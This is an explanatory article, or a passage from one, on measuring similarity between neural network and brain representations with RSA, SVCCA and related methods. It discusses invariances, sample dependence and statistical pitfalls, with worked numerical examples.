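# Comparing neural representations with RSA, SVCCA and CKA, and the assumption of independent samples

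## Representations, samples and what counts as similar

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, each of which computes a number, called its activity, from a weighted sum of numbers from other units. Researchers who train two networks on the same task often want to know whether both do it in the same way, and neuroscientists ask the same about a network and a brain area, or about two brains. To compare two systems, they can use a measure of representational similarity, which is a single score computed from the activity of both systems on the same inputs. Three widely used measures are representational similarity analysis (RSA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). The broader subject is called representational alignment, which Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) define in *Getting Aligned on Representational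 Alignment* as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree.

RSA, SVCCA and CKA all start from a table of samples. In many systems of interest, those samples depend on one another. For example, in a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, each state depends on the one before. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, object to RSA on this ground, using the term more broadly than usual to include SVCCA and CKA. They write that RSA assumes independence between samples, while dependence between states is the defining feature of a dynamical system. Whether the objection holds depends partly on what goes into the scores.

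### Why not compare unit by unit

Comparing two networks by matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on fails because the numbering of units is arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that shuffling the units within a layer, and shuffling their outgoing weights to match, produces a network with exactly the same outputs. A unit-by-unit comparison would show a large difference between the original network and its shuffled copy.

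Most units in one network have no close counterpart in another, so reordering the units can't fully align the two. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached nearly the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For each unit in one network, they looked for the most correlated unit in the same layer of another. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Groups of units in different networks tended to cover the same low-dimensional spaces of activity, but the units divided those spaces among themselves differently.

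Results are similar for language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that again differed only in their random start. They correlated units across networks over 100 million tokens (the word fragments that such a model reads), then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the other network's units. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 units had an excess correlation above 0.5. In a follow-up on the small model, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found a share of 5.7% late in training, but this depends heavily on the cut-off, with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The problem is worse for brains because, as Chen and colleagues remark, it is nearly impossible to match individual neurons recorded from two animals.

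*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), however, proves that units must match under certain conditions. If one network's activity at two adjacent layers is an exact affine function (a linear map plus a constant shift) of the other's, then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses has a partner in the other network, equal to it up to rescaling. This is because a rectifying unit, which outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through, has a kink at zero, and an affine map cannot remove a kink. The two networks' kinks therefore have to line up. A network with no units to spare on a hard task uses all of them, so all of them match. The low counts in GPT-2 suggest that ordinary trained networks are some way from meeting these conditions. Even where the theorem applies, researchers still have to find out which units correspond.

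### The activity matrix

Two networks can be compared by giving them the same inputs. We feed n inputs to the first network and record the activity of p chosen units in an n × p activity matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. The same inputs give a matrix Y for the second network, which also has n rows but may have a different number of columns. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) set up the problem this way in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA to neural networks, and look for a function s(X, Y) that returns one number.

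Each row of the activity matrix is a sample and each column is a unit. The network's representation is the activity of the chosen units over all the samples. This record is always partial. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes such matrices as approximations to each network's input-output map at a finite set of points, and other points could give a different answer. Depending on the study, a sample may be an image, an experimental trial, a token in a text or a time step.

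Before comparing representations, one centres each column by subtracting its mean. This removes constant offsets, which the next layer could cancel anyway by adjusting its constant term. A unit that stays at 5 and rises to 6 for some inputs then has the same centred values as one that stays at 0 and rises to 1 for the same inputs.

### Three changes that may or may not matter

Choosing a similarity score means choosing which differences between representations to ignore. An invariance is a change to the representation that doesn't affect the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds in the literature. Centring removes constant shifts, and reordering the units is a special case of rotation or reflection, so the real choice is among three.

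The widest transformation is the invertible linear map, which replaces X by XA for some invertible p by p matrix A. For example, tripling one unit's activity and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the next layer's input unchanged. More generally, if the next layer computes XW, replacing its weights W with A⁻¹W compensates for any invertible A, because (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. The map does generally change the distances and angles between samples.

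A rotation or reflection replaces X with XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ is the identity matrix). The simplest example swaps two units. Another rotates two units by 45 degrees, which spreads the activity of each over both. All distances and angles between samples stay the same.

Uniform scaling multiplies the whole matrix by one positive number, as happens when one laboratory records in volts and another in millivolts. All distances between samples change by the same factor, so the cloud of samples keeps its shape.

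Any invertible linear map is equivalent to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch by a separate factor along each axis, then another rotation or reflection. Kornblith and colleagues note that a score invariant to rotations, reflections and unequal stretching is therefore invariant to every invertible linear map. The dispute is over whether a score should be invariant to unequal stretching.

Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued that stretching a representation should not affect its measured similarity to another, because a following layer can undo the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues disagree, because training by gradient descent is itself sensitive to stretching. It makes the fastest progress along the directions in which activity varies most, and networks trained from different random starts share their directions of largest variation. A measure that ignores how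 much activity varies along each direction relative to the others therefore discards something the networks have in common.

Their other objection is that a score invariant to all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between networks when there are too few samples. Suppose X and Y hold the responses of two layers, each with 4,096 units, to the same 1,000 images. If the rows of each matrix span as many directions as 1,000 samples allow, some invertible map carries X exactly onto Y, whatever the two networks compute, so the score must be the same for every such pair. This seems decisive against full linear invariance when samples are few. It has less force when there are many more samples than units. The choice of invariance then depends on whether one wants to know what a later layer could read out or how the samples are arranged.

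### Procrustes distance

One measure follows directly from the decision to disregard rotations and reflections and nothing else. The Procrustes distance between two activity matrices of equal width is

d(X, Y) = min over orthogonal Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In words, turn and flip the second cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the first, with each sample held to its own partner, and measure what is left.

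No trial and error is necessary. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 trace(QᵀYᵀX),

and only the last term depends on Q. Write YᵀX = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. The trace is largest at Q = UVᵀ, where it equals the sum of those singular values. The minimum squared distance is therefore ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice that sum.

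*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that this distance is a true metric. It is symmetric, and if two networks are each close to a third, they cannot be far from each other. The usual scores from RSA, CKA and canonical correlation do not guarantee the second property. To compare networks of unequal width, one can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. Uniform scaling changes the distance as defined here, but dividing each centred matrix by its own norm first removes this effect.

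### Rows that stand alone and rows that do not

In a feedforward network, activity passes through the layers in one direction. Row i of the activity matrix is a fixed function of input i, x(i) = g(u(i)), where u(i) is the input and g is the network's computation up to the chosen layer. Reordering the inputs therefore only reorders the rows, and removing one input leaves the other rows unchanged.

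A recurrent network follows a different rule:

x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t)).

The state x(t), the list of all unit activities at time t, depends on the current input u(t) and the previous state through the rule x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t)). Applying this rule three times gives x(3) = f(f(f(x(0), u(1)), u(2)), u(3)), so the third row, x(3), depends on all three inputs, their order and the starting state. Removing one input may change every later row.

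The two cases are less distinct than their names suggest. GPT-2 has no recurrent loop, but its activations at each token also depend on the tokens before it. Gurnee and colleagues describe one unit that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. With tokens as samples, that unit's entry in one row depends on the input for the row above.

In dynamical systems, a trajectory is the ordered sequence of states that a system passes through. It follows the vector field, which gives the direction and speed of change at each possible state. When the input u is held constant, the network's step from a state x is f(x, u) − x, which can be pictured as an arrow at x. A fixed point is a state where this arrow has zero length, so a system placed there stays there. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system moves toward from all nearby states. A saddle is a fixed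 point that the system approaches from nearby states along some directions and moves away from along others.

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) use a memory task called the 1-bit flip-flop as their running example in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*. The network receives occasional positive or negative pulses and has to output the sign of the latest one. A simple solution has two attractors, one per sign, with a saddle between them. A strong enough pulse pushes the state across the saddle, and the state then settles at the other attractor. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on a version with three independent bits. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, roughly at the corners of a cube.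 An attractor can also be a set of points. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks to hold a direction in memory. The fixed points in these networks form an approximate ring, and the position on the ring stores the direction.

An activity matrix from such a network contains trajectories, not the vector field, so it has no rows for states the network never visits. Saddles are a particular problem because almost no starting state ends up at one. Chen and colleagues point out that running the system forward therefore does not find them, even if they are important to how it works.

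### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Between pulses, a flip-flop network's state barely changes, so successive rows of its activity matrix are nearly identical. Autocorrelation measures this similarity as the correlation of a signal with itself at a later time. If each value of a signal is 0.9 times the previous value plus independent noise, the long-run autocorrelation is 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten.

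Samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when all come from the same probability distribution and knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Photographs drawn at random from a very large collection are approximately i.i.d. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the samples' joint distribution stay the same under any reordering, so that the index is immaterial (*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, 2020). I.i.d. samples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable samples need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, but an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Centring also introduces a slight dependence between samples, because subtracting the column means makes the n rows sum to zero, so any n − 1 of them determine the last.

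The autocorrelated signal doesn't meet even the weaker condition. After it has run for a while, its values all have the same distribution, but neighbouring values resemble each other and distant ones do not, and shuffling destroys that pattern.

### Four samples and two units

We can try out the scores on two networks that each have two units and receive the same four samples. Let a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Network X has the columns a and b, and network Y has the columns 3a and b.

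| Sample | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Every column already has mean zero, and a and b are uncorrelated. The samples could be four photographs, where column a separates indoor from outdoor scenes and column b separates day from night. Both representations contain both distinctions, but the indoor-outdoor difference is three times as large in Y. Plotted, the samples of X form a square with sides of 2, and those of Y form a 6 by 2 rectangle. An invertible linear map can turn the square into the rectangle by stretching the first axis, but no rotation, reflection or uniform scaling can.

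The same numbers could have come from a recurrent network at four successive moments. If the rows of X are read from top to bottom, the state crosses the square diagonally between the second and third steps. A different system might visit the same corners in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 and move around the edge. Reordering the rows of both matrices in the same way changes the motion but not the Procrustes distance between them. This raises the question of what happens to a similarity score when the rows are successive states of one process.

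## RSA: comparing tables of distances between samples

RSA compares distances between samples, so it doesn't need to match units across networks. For n samples, the distances between all pairs within one network form an n × n table, the dissimilarity matrix. Two networks that receive the same samples have tables of the same size, even if the networks have different numbers of units. The RSA score measures how well the two tables agree, usually as a correlation.

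### Where RSA came from

Comparing similarities goes back to mathematical psychology, where Shepard and Chipman published an early analysis in 1970. Edelman (1996) applied the idea to vision and developed the argument in *Representation is representation of similarities* (1998). His proposal requires only that similarities among shapes in the world correspond to similarities among their internal representations, which avoids the very difficult computation of reconstructing the exact geometry of every shape in view. If a cup is more like a bowl than like a chair, the internal state for the cup must be more like the state for the bowl than like the state for the chair, but it need not resemble a cup.

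In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) used distances between activations to compare artificial networks. Networks that learned the same categorisation task arrived at similar representations even when they had different input encodings and numbers of hidden units.

Neuroscientists had a harder matching problem. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, electrodes record single cells, and the units of a computational model correspond to neither voxels nor cells. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed using dissimilarity matrices to relate all of these to one another and to behaviour.

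*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared the responses of two monkeys and four people to 92 images of objects. The monkey data came from 674 single cells and the human data from 316 voxels per person, all in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Across the 4,186 pairs of images, monkey and human distances had a correlation of 0.49. Animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters in both species, but these clusters did not explain all of the agreement, because the correlation was still 0.51 among pairs of animate objects and 0.20 among pairs of inanimate ones. Among the 12 human faces, which give only 66 pairs, it was close to zero.

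### From two activity matrices to one score

In RSA studies the samples usually go by the name of conditions, and each is typically a stimulus. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose n samples and record the activity of both systems for each, which gives the activity matrices X and Y.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of rows.
3. Keep only the entries above the diagonal. The table is symmetric and each sample is at distance zero from itself, so these n(n − 1)/2 entries contain all the information.
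4. Compare the two lists of entries.

Time-resolved RSA repeats these steps at each moment after the stimulus appears.

For the square and the rectangle in the four-sample example, the squared Euclidean distances are:

| Pair of samples | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Network Y | 4 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation between the two lists is about 0.59. It measures how close one list is to a straight-line function of the other, so it doesn't change if we multiply all distances in one network by a positive number or add a constant to them.

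Spearman's correlation is about 0.87. It replaces each distance with its rank, so changes that preserve the order of the distances don't affect it. Both networks have their largest distances along the diagonals of the figure, and Spearman's correlation ignores how much larger they are.

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths (the square roots of their sums of squares). Here it is 0.91. Unlike Pearson's correlation, it changes when we add a constant to the distances, because it treats a distance of zero as meaningful.

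Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, recommend choosing among these measures based on what a model is meant to predict. Rank correlation suits a model that predicts only the order of the distances, while cosine similarity suits one that predicts their ratios. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, use a variant called topological RSA, which depends even less on exact distances.

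Ties also affect the score, and four of the six distances in X are equal. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) warn that the standard Spearman coefficient favours matrices with ties. They prefer its average over random ways of breaking the ties, which is about 0.69 here. The same pair of networks can therefore score anywhere from 0.59 to 0.91 depending on the comparison method, so a score means little unless the method is named.

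Including the diagonal would raise the Pearson correlation in the example from 0.59 to 0.83, because every sample has distance zero from itself in both networks. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* shows in simulations that this error can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data sets.

As with the Procrustes distance, reordering the samples of both networks in the same way changes none of these scores.

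### What each distance ignores

Rotating or reflecting a representation doesn't change the Euclidean distances between samples, but stretching it more in one direction than another does, so the square and the rectangle do not get a perfect score. The comparison step then removes the effect of uniform scaling.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used correlation distance, which is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two samples' activity across units. It does not depend on the average activity over units or the overall strength of the pattern, so if one image evokes the same pattern as another at twice the strength, the distance between them is zero. Correlation distance is not invariant to rotation in general, because subtracting the average over units removes the direction in which all units rise together, and a rotation usually moves some other direction into its place. Correlation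 distance is also undefined for samples 1 and 4 of network X, because the two units are equally active in each of those samples.

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along directions with more measurement noise. If δ is the difference between two rows and Σ is the covariance of the noise across units, the squared distance is δΣ⁻¹δᵀ. An invertible linear map A turns δ into δA and, if it also acts on the noise, Σ into AᵀΣA. The A's then cancel, so the distance is invariant to every such map. Whether RSA is invariant to unequal stretching therefore depends on the choice of distance.

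Noise also makes measured distances too large on average. If two conditions evoke the same activity, their true distance is zero, but noisy measurements of them will still differ, so the measured squared distance will be positive. Cross-validation corrects this bias by using repeated recordings. Suppose two independent runs give the differences δ + e₁ and δ + e₂, where δ is the true difference and the noise terms average zero. The inner product of the first difference with itself averages ‖δ‖² plus the noise variance, whereas its inner product with the second averages ‖δ‖². The cross-validated estimate can be negative, and it varies more from experiment to experiment. With two runs, the part of its variance that comes from noise alone is twice as large as without cross-validation, but this increase shrinks as runs are added.

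A constant bias doesn't affect Pearson correlation, which ignores added constants, but a bias that differs between pairs can distort the comparison of models. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no signal, in which the noise of neighbouring conditions (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4) had a correlation of 0.15. In fMRI this can happen when an experiment always presents the conditions in the same sequence. The correlation makes the expected squared distance between neighbours 15% smaller than between other pairs. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while another grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Judged by Pearson correlation, the first model fit better in 76.8% of the simulations, although the data contained only noise. With cross-validated distances, each model fit better half the time.

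Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found a related bias in the usual analysis of fMRI data, which estimates a pattern for each condition by regression and then compares the patterns. The estimation adds spurious structure to the similarities. In both cases, dependence between measurements changes the score itself, so a better significance test would not correct it.

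### Entries that share samples

The entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not independent, even when the samples are, because each of the n samples is used in n − 1 distances. An unusual response to one of the 92 images would affect 91 distances.

We can calculate the strength of this dependence in a simple case. Suppose each unit's activity on each sample is an independent normal variable with variance σ². For one unit, the differences x(i) − x(j) and x(i) − x(k) each have variance 2σ². Their covariance is σ², because they share x(i), so their correlation is 1/2. Squaring two normal variables with mean zero also squares their correlation, so squared distances that share a sample have a correlation of 1/4. Squared distances with no sample in common are uncorrelated.

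Two unrelated networks may both fit this description. Their RSA score depends on products of matching entries, and the products for two pairs that share a sample have a correlation of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. With 92 samples, each pair shares a sample with 180 other pairs. The variance of the score is then about 1 + 180/16 = 12.25 times what it would be with 4,186 independent entries, and its standard error is about 3.5 times as large. A standard correlation test that assumes independent entries will therefore give far too many significant results.

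Kriegeskorte and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling the image labels. Each shuffle reorders the rows and columns of one matrix together, so distances that shared an image before the shuffle still share one afterwards. They compared the observed correlation of 0.49 with the correlations from 10,000 shuffles and got a p-value below 0.0001.

Shuffling tests whether two matrices are unrelated, but researchers often want to know whether one model predicts brain data better than another, and whether it would still do so with different stimuli. To test this, Schütt and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new data sets, with replacement, from the original one to estimate how much a result would vary between experiments. They draw whole conditions and rebuild the matrices from them. When a condition is drawn more than once, they leave out the distances between its copies, which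 are zero in every matrix.

In their simulations, they constructed two models that performed equally well over 1,000 conditions and compared them on smaller random selections of those conditions. Tests that allowed for variation between subjects but not for the choice of conditions gave more false positives as the number of subjects grew. With 40 subjects, the false positive rate reached 60%, against an intended 5%. Adding subjects makes the result more precise for the conditions in the experiment, but does not show whether it holds for other conditions.

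Drawing subjects and conditions at the same time creates a different problem, because it counts the variance from measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by also running the bootstrap over subjects alone and over conditions alone, each of which counts the noise once. The corrected variance is

2(V_subjects + V_conditions) − V_both,

where each V is a bootstrap estimate. The noise then counts 2 × (1 + 1) − 3 = 1 time. In their simulations this was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 conditions. Both shuffling and the bootstrap treat the samples as interchangeable, which successive time steps of a trajectory are not.

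Dependence between entries also affects which model fits best, since a plain correlation gives redundant entries too much influence. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive the covariance matrix V of the estimated distances and use it to reweight the comparison. If d and m are the lists of distances from the data and the model, written as columns, their whitened cosine similarity is

dᵀV⁻¹m / √((dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)).

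With ordinary distances, this is equivalent to linear CKA. With cross-validated distances, it chose between models almost as well as the theoretically best test for normally distributed data. But when Schütt and colleagues tried to identify areas of mouse visual cortex from their dissimilarity matrices, unwhitened comparisons did better for some areas, although whitened ones did better on average.

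Schütt and colleagues also generated artificial fMRI data from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and tested whether RSA could identify that layer by comparing the data with every layer. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of simulations. But correct uncertainty estimates don't prevent errors caused by wrong assumptions about the measurements. In a version where the analyst did not know how each voxel averages over nearby units, some analyses that ignored the averaging systematically picked the wrong layer.

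### Different features, same distances

Two systems can also have a high RSA score because of the stimuli. Suppose the objects in a stimulus set with similar shapes also have similar glossiness. A system that encodes only shape and one that encodes only glossiness will then have similar dissimilarity matrices. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. When the score between the same two systems changes with the stimuli, they call it a modulation effect.

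Their simplest simulation produces both effects from 100 points in a plane, divided into two clusters. Similarity in one system depends on the distance between points, and in the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the clusters are centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are far apart and in different directions from the origin, so the two systems' similarities are highly correlated. Moving the centres to (1, 1) and (8, 8) keeps the clusters far apart but puts them in much the same direction, and the correlation is low.

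In the next simulation, one network learned to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. Others learned from copies in which the position of a single coloured pixel revealed the category. These networks were perfect with the pixel present and near chance without it, so they relied on the pixel. For some of them, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that the distances between their positions matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between these networks and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances, and it was low for all the pixel networks on unaltered images.

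In a comparison with recordings from macaque IT cortex, a network that relied entirely on a small white patch scored as high as a network trained on natural images. As in the pixel experiment, the researchers had arranged the patches to copy the target's distances, and a real stimulus set is unlikely to contain such a close copy by accident.

They therefore ran another test with human IT data for the 92 images from the monkey and human comparison. This time they placed the pixels by category without using the brain data, so that pixels for animate objects were closer to one another than to pixels for inanimate objects. The pixel network still scored as high as one trained on natural images, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. This is the most worrying of the four results, because many visual features could follow the same hierarchy of categories. Dujmović and colleagues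 acknowledge that it does not show that such features explain published scores. They criticize conclusions about mechanism, but still consider RSA useful for testing specific hypotheses about which distances a representation should have.

One possible defence of RSA is that a system's representation consists only of the relations among its internal states. On this view, two systems with the same distances represent the stimuli in the same way, whatever features they use. This definition answers the mimic effect, but the modulation effect remains a problem because the same two systems can have similar distances for one set of stimuli and different distances for another.

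Schütt and colleagues partly answer the objection. They note that correlations between dissimilarity matrices tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in every representation. A significant score therefore indicates little more than some shared information about the stimuli. They advise comparing each model's score with those of rival models and with the noise ceiling, an estimate of the score the true model would reach given noise and differences between subjects.

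This advice rules out many weak conclusions, but it would not have revealed the confound in the patch network, which scored as high as the natural-image network. The bootstrap would also have missed it, because it draws new data sets from the same confounded stimuli. Removing the patch did separate the networks. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, therefore call for experiments that manipulate images to remove such confounds. Switching to another measure may not be enough, because Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, raise a similar objection to Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data.

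## SVCCA: matching directions of activity

SVCCA matches weighted sums of units, whereas RSA avoids matching units by comparing samples with one another. If the average of units 3 and 8 in one network rises and falls with unit 5 minus unit 2 in another, the networks share a pattern of activity, even if no single unit in one resembles any single unit in the other. SVCCA finds such pairs using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the method to work by Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936.

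### Canonical correlation analysis

Take two centred activity matrices X and Y with p₁ and p₂ columns, where p₁ is no larger than p₂. CCA then works as follows:

1. Choose a weight for every unit in both networks so that the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units have the highest possible correlation across the n samples. This correlation is ρ₁, the first canonical correlation.
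2. Look for the most correlated pair of weighted sums again, but require each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sum from the same network. This gives ρ₂.
3. Continue until there are p₁ pairs.

Researchers often call such a weighted sum a direction, because its weights define a direction in the space that has one axis per unit.

When each network has one unit, CCA gives the absolute value of the ordinary correlation between them. Geometrically, each unit's column is a point in n-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of a network's units form a flat subspace, such as a plane for two units. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two networks' subspaces. They are all 1 when the subspaces coincide and all 0 when they are perpendicular.

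No step-by-step search is necessary. First, replace each matrix with an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually uncorrelated columns of length 1 that spans the same subspace:

Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).

This assumes that no unit is an exact weighted sum of the others. Any weighted sum of X's units with length 1 equals Q_X u for some vector u of length 1, and any such sum for Y equals Q_Y v, where v also has length 1. The correlation between the two sums is uᵀQ_XᵀQ_Y v. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which is the first canonical correlation. The other singular values are the later canonical correlations.

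Kornblith and colleagues consider two ways to turn these into one score:

- the mean correlation, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁)/p₁
- the mean squared correlation, (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p₁²)/p₁, which equals ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖²/p₁

Squaring reduces the influence of weak correlations. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 but a mean square of 0.41.

If both networks have p units, the squared Procrustes distance between Q_X and Q_Y is 2p times (1 − the mean correlation). CCA therefore amounts to rescaling both clouds of samples to have the same spread in every direction, then comparing them by Procrustes distance.

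In the four-sample example, X has the columns a and b, and Y has 3a and b. Dividing each column by its length gives a/2 and b/2 in both networks, so Q_X and Q_Y are identical and both canonical correlations are 1. The square and the rectangle therefore match perfectly under CCA, whereas their RSA scores were between 0.59 and 0.91. The canonical correlations are all 1 whenever Y = XA for an invertible matrix A, because the columns of XA span the same subspace as those of X.

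CCA does detect when two networks make different distinctions. Suppose a third network, Z, has the columns a and c, where c = (1, −1, −1, 1) is uncorrelated with both a and b. The canonical correlations between Y and Z are 1 (for the shared column a) and 0, so both summaries equal 0.5.

### Removing the directions with little variance

CCA ignores how much activity varies along each direction, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. Suppose two layers of 200 units share 50 strong directions exactly, while their other 150 directions contain weak, unrelated noise. Even with unlimited samples, the mean correlation is only 0.25, although the shared directions account for almost all of the variance in each layer.

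*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by adding a step before CCA. A singular value decomposition of each activity matrix finds its directions in order of decreasing variance. SVCCA keeps just enough of them to explain a chosen share of the variance, usually 99%, and applies CCA to the directions it kept. The score is the mean of the resulting correlations.

The researchers justified the cut by arguing that many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. To test how many directions a layer needs, they trained two copies of an image classifier from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used SVCCA to find the directions that the copies shared, then restricted a layer's output to the top few. In a layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer, without retraining. It took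 many more randomly chosen units to do as well. This shows that most of the layer's directions are unnecessary for the task, but it is only indirect evidence that low-variance directions are mostly noise, because the experiment did not rank directions by variance alone.

The same experiment helps explain why matching single units works poorly. Even 100 well-chosen units could not match the accuracy of the top 20 directions, so each direction must be spread over at least five units on average.

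The cut also makes the score sensitive to stretching. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map does not change which subspace SVCCA keeps. Suppose one network has the columns 10a and b, and another has a and 10b. CCA still gives two correlations of 1. But column 10a accounts for 100/101 of the first network's variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA discards b. In the other network it discards a, which leaves it comparing a with b. These are uncorrelated, so the score falls from 1 to 0. This case is extreme, but it shows that SVCCA either counts a direction fully or ignores it.

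Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, so the analyst must also choose whether to treat each position as a separate sample or each filter at each position as a separate unit. For a layer with 64 filters on a 16 by 16 grid and 1,000 images, the first option gives a tall activity matrix with 256,000 rows and 64 columns, and the second gives a wide one with 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns. Raghu and colleagues recommend the tall matrix for comparing two versions of the same layer, and the wide one for comparing different layers, whose positions do not correspond. The tall matrix has 256 rows per image, which are not independent because neighbouring positions usually receive overlapping parts of the image. The wide matrix has far more units than samples, which is a worse problem for CCA.

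### Layers converge from the bottom up

To study how representations develop, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer of a network at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. In both a plain convolutional network and a residual network (which has connections that skip layers), the layers nearest the input generally reached their final form first. The very top layers were an exception.

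This suggested a way to train with less computation, called Freeze Training. It stops updating the lowest layer early in training, then freezes the others one by one from the bottom up. On CIFAR-10, this saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. The result supports the bottom-up pattern without relying on a similarity score, because freezing layers that still needed much more training should have reduced accuracy.

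*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) found the same order in recurrent networks trained to predict text. Cosine and Euclidean distance also showed it, but less clearly. In a deeper network, the result changed noticeably when they gave all canonical correlations equal weight, so the conclusion depended partly on how they averaged the correlations.

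### Projection-weighted CCA

Another reason Morcos and colleagues questioned the plain mean was that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final version kept changing long after performance had levelled off. To test whether the directions that were still changing mattered, they compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and selected the 100 most and 100 least correlated directions. The most correlated directions remained stable for the rest of training, while the others soon became uncorrelated with their earlier form. The researchers concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise.

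Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA, keeps all directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity. Let h_i be the i-th canonical direction of X, scaled to length 1, and let x_j be the column for unit j. The weight of ρ_i is

α_i = |⟨h_i, x₁⟩| + |⟨h_i, x₂⟩| + … + |⟨h_i, x_p₁⟩|,

where ⟨h, x⟩ is the inner product. The score is the sum of the α_i ρ_i divided by the sum of the α_i.

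For networks Y and Z above, the canonical correlations were 1 and 0. In Y, the shared direction a/2 has weight ⟨a/2, 3a⟩ = 6 and the other direction has weight ⟨b/2, b⟩ = 2, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75. If we take the weights from Z, both are 2 and the score is 0.5. The measure is therefore not symmetric, and anyone who reports it should state which network the weights came from. It is also not invariant to rotation in general, because a sum of absolute values depends on how the activity is divided among the units.

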